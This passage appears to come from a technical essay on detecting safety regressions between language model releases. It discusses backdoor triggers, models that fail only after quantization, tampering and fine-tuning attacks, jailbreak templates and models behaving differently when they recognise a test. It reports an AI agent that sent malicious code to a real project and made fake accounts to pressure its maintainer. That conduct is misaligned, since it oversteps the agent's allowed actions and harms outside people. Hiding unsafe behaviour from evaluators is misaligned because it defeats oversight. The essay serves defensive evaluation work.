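The longer a set of anchor probes stays in use, the more likely developers are to train on it, deliberately or not. A model can then learn to refuse those particular prompts without gaining any margin on others, especially if the set is small and fixed.

MLCommons keeps its attacks secret for this reason. Its 264 requests come from a public set, but Maple and colleagues plan to take future ones from a private collection. OpenAI generated half of its fixed jailbreak prompts with an attacking model that was not used to produce Astra's training data.

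A developer can combine anchors with unseen probes. For each release, the tester writes new prompts for the same rungs, calibrates them on the reference version and compares them with the anchors. The developer's training team should see neither set. If a new version's resistance improves by 1.0 in log-odds on the anchors but only 0.1 on the unseen probes, it has probably learned the anchors. The unseen probes are then the better measure, and the tester should replace the anchors after running both sets on the same version.

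## Losses of safety that low-effort attacks miss

A developer can choose probes well, hold some back and still approve a model version that has become much less safe. A mildly reworded request can reveal a loss of safety only in the version tested, and only in the kind of resistance that the rewording challenges. The result can also mislead if the update changes how well the model interprets requests or how often it treats a request as a test.

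### Harm that appears only after a trigger or a conversion

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular word, phrase or situation appears in its input. Without that trigger, its refusal margins may match those of a sound model, in which case an attack that lacks the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. The developer in the earlier example ran 240 different prompts ten times each. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger by chance, the probability that any of the 240 did would be about 2.4%, and repeating them wouldn't raise it. A strong search may also miss the trigger, because a nearly correct one may not change the model's behavior in any way that could guide the search.

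Someone can plant a backdoor in a model by adding poisoned examples to its training data. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that this may be easier than people had believed.

Harm can also stay hidden until someone converts the model into another form. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, altered four open models so that they behaved normally as published but misbehaved after quantization, pruning (deleting some of the parameters) or merging with another model. They tried three kinds of misbehavior and 13 conversions on each model, and in 137 of the 156 combinations, the converted model misbehaved at least 20% of the time. Only one of the three kinds was complying with harmful requests, so the total doesn't show how often refusals failed. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial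 Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, reported rates of compliance with harmful requests as high as 97.69% after quantizing models that had behaved normally at full precision.

In both studies, researchers built the models to fail, so the results provide little evidence about the accidental effects of compression. The results matter most to teams that download a model from a stranger, rely on its published safety results and then compress it.

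The probes in this case are strong enough, but the tester has run them on the wrong version of the model. Zhan and colleagues exposed the harmful compliance by sending plain harmful requests to the converted models. If a converted model complies with 20% of such requests, 14 of them have a 96% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Zhan and colleagues therefore urge developers to evaluate models in the form that people will use. A developer who serves a model at three levels of precision should test all three, perhaps starting with a short set of plain harmful requests on each.

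Triggers have no such simple remedy. Testers can vary the language, date, system instructions and tools in their probes, and developers can control who contributes training data, but neither measure would reliably reveal a trigger that nobody suspects.

### Weaknesses that ordinary prompts don't reach

Weak attacks are useful partly because resistance to one attack often gives some evidence of resistance to others. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how far this holds. They used eight methods to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved 65 versions of the model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks, including gradient searches, and six tampering attacks, which change a model's parameters or internal state instead of only its prompt. The table shows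 accuracy on hazardous biology questions for the original model and the best version from each of four methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
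| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best of five prompt attacks raised the rerouted model's score by only 2 points, but tampering raised it by 40. Most of the knowledge was still in the model. An update that made this knowledge easier to reach could have left the score near its minimum under every low-effort attack.

Across the 65 versions, three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of the 11 attacks, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. But when Che and colleagues used four prompt attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt attack, the predictions explained only 59% of the variation (a correlation of 0.77). Allowing tampering attacks among the four predictors raised this to 69% (a correlation of 0.83).

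The 65 versions differed greatly from one another, and an attack that distinguishes very different models may not track the small change between two releases that a regression test is meant to detect. Che and colleagues also found no clear relationship between tampering and prompt attacks in nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, the behavior that matters here, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

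Fine-tuning was more useful as a cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and a secret attack from AISI on 60. It needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A developer could count the training steps each version withstands, much as a tester counts the attempts a search needs. This measures a real threat to a model with public parameters, but it is indirect evidence for a closed model, which users can't retrain unless the developer lets them.

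Equal scores on one test can also hide different kinds of damage. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made two small open models unsafe in three ways: training them on harmful answers, rewarding harmful answers through reinforcement learning, and editing out an internal feature linked to refusal. All three methods produced harmfulness scores near the maximum of 5 on plain requests. They then told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. In Qwen2.5 7B, this cut the score from 5.0 to 1.0 after reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 after training on harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores fell to similar levels, 2.7 and 2.5 respectively. The instruction could reveal how much of the tendency to refuse survives, but the result depends on the model.

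### A new base model brings new weaknesses

Probes chosen on one version of a model are most likely to miss a loss of safety when the developer replaces the underlying model instead of adjusting it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 models of 1 billion parameters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then applied the same safety training twice to each pretrained model, producing two separate versions. Each version answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

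| What differs between two models | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Best of 91 templates stays the best |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the later training | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Random seed of pretraining | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Pretraining data as well | 0.779 | – |

Changing only the order of the examples in later training barely affected which prompts worked. Starting from a new pretraining run had a much larger effect, even with identical data. A tester who kept only the best template would usually be using the wrong one after such a change.

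A broad set of prompts carried over better. The top 10% of prompts, ranked by how often they broke one model, were about 93% as successful against a model from another run on the same data. But success depended heavily on which template was paired with which request, so testers should try each template on many requests rather than a few. These models are tiny by current standards, and it isn't known whether pretraining seeds matter as much in large ones.

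### When ability changes instead of willingness

An attack that disguises a request succeeds only if the model can understand the request and is willing to answer it. Let u be the probability that the model decodes the request and is able to answer, and c the probability that it complies when it can. Then

p = u·c

and a change in p can come from either. The table gives two invented updates.

| Update | Able to answer (u) | Complies if able (c) | Attack success (p) |
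|---|---|---|---|
| Better decoding | 20% → 80% | 50% → 50% | 10% → 40% |
| Damage plus weaker refusals | 80% → 50% | 50% → 80% | 40% → 40% |

The first update looks like a loss of 1.8 in log-odds, although the model's tendency to comply has not increased. The model gives more harmful answers, which matters to users, but the developer would misjudge the cause. After the second update, a loss of 1.4 does not show up at all.

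Models differ widely in how well they can work with ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much accuracy models lost on science questions put through 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. If a developer replaced a weaker model with a stronger one, cipher probes would probably succeed more often even if the new model refused just as firmly.

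A low score under attack can be poor evidence of safety if the model is too damaged to answer well. In Che and colleagues' tests, tamper attack resistance was the only method that withstood most of the fine-tuning attacks, but the model it produced could hardly hold a conversation. It scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

Harmless control tasks can separate ability from willingness. The tester disguises ordinary questions the same way as the harmful requests and records how often each version answers correctly. Dividing the attack's success rate by the control's success rate estimates c. In the first update above, this gives 10%/20% for the old version and 40%/80% for the new one, or 50% for both. With 400 attempts of each kind per version, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points for the old version and 6 for the new one. The estimate is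 poor when the model rarely understands the disguise, so probes that both versions can understand are better.

The controls must resemble the harmful requests in length, vocabulary and difficulty. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbroken models lost 21.8% of their accuracy on the benchmark that required the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on the one that required the least. Easy controls would therefore overstate a model's ability to carry out a difficult harmful task. The tester should also record refusals of the controls separately, because a model may refuse anything in a suspicious format. Counting these refusals as failures to understand would make the model look less capable and more willing to comply than it is.

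Some of the control requests should be impossible to fulfill. Kabir and Tiganj found that models trained by reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests also invented facts about things that don't exist and claimed to have taken actions that were unavailable to them. A judge that looks only for refusals would count these false claims as successful attacks.

Mild rewordings have an advantage here over stronger disguises because changes in comprehension should affect them much less. Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks without ciphers reduced the accuracy of every model above Haiku 4.5 by only a small fraction.

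### Models that recognize a test

If a model behaves more safely when it recognizes a test, an update that makes it recognize more tests can hide a loss of safety. Suppose a probe succeeds 5% of the time when the model recognizes the test. Before the update, the model recognizes 2% of tests, and the probe succeeds in 40% of the others. After the update, it recognizes 60% of tests, and the probe succeeds in 60% of the others. The measured success rate falls from 39% to 27%, even though the updated model is less safe when it doesn't recognize the test.

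AISI encountered this problem after a serious incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how common such behavior was. They recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to anyone outside the task.

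Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

If Mythos 5.1 still attacked in 60% of the runs where it didn't recognize the test, recognition alone could explain the whole fall in its attack rate only if it recognized the test in 99.5% of all runs and never attacked in those. Some real improvement seems likely, but the test can't show how much.

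A model that suspects it is being tested can also look less safe than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

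The evidence on whether models refuse more when they suspect a test is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being tested had little causal effect on open models' benchmark behavior, whereas Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusals in Kimi K2.5. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B refused more often when its reasoning mentioned a test, but this is only a correlation, and openly dangerous requests might well prompt both suspicion and refusal.

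Looking inside the model helps, but the results can be misread. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found 5,000 neurons linked to mentions of being tested. Holding them at their usual values nearly eliminated such mentions, and in the model QwQ-32B it also reduced refusals. This drop in refusals does not show that the model had refused only because it noticed the test, since the missing mentions explained just 4% to 10% of the drop. Restoring the neurons' direct contribution to refusal brought back about half of the lost refusals while mentions of tests stayed rare, so about half of the drop came from that contribution.

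Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to follow a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in ordinary use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still followed the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests. For a smaller model, the difference was 65 points.

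Developers should therefore report how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, as well as how often it happens. In the November post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. One way to find out is to run each probe in an obviously artificial form and in one that resembles real use, then compare the two results for each model version.

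In AISI's investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every observed run. A test that only asks questions would have missed this behavior, so developers of AI agents also need probes that give the model a long task to finish.

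### Models trained on the probes

Training on a set of probes doesn't always produce a misleading score. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Attack success fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and by 26.1% on new requests, so nearly all of the improvement carried over.

Separate guard models, which classify prompts as safe or harmful, may generalize less well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 public ones. The new prompts hid harmful intent in their context while the public ones stated it openly, so some of the gap is probably because the new prompts were harder to classify.

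A random split into public and private prompts would avoid this problem, because both sets should be equally hard. Maple and colleagues describe more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set.

### Choosing the additional test

Strong attacks are the main way to find weaknesses that low-effort prompts miss. A developer could run them on major releases and whenever the base model changes, and use low-effort prompts for the smaller updates in between. Developers who publish their models' parameters should include fine-tuning among the attacks, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it.

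Inspecting a model's internals is most useful when its behavior in a test may differ from its behavior elsewhere, either because it may recognize the test or because testers suspect that a trigger changes its behavior. Outside evaluators often lack the access this requires. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception and similar risks, argues that outsiders need access to model internals to counter a model's awareness of being tested, whether or not the model states it. Testers with that access still have to check that an intervention changes the model's recognition of the test without directly weakening its refusals.

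Testers mostly need broader coverage to deal with compressed versions, new base models, changes in ability and training on the probes. They can still get it with low-effort attacks, by running the same rewordings on every version that users receive, trying more pairings of template and request, and adding harmless controls and a private set of prompts. For an AI agent, testers also need to include long tasks, which cost more to run but can reveal actions that the model calls wrong when asked about them directly.
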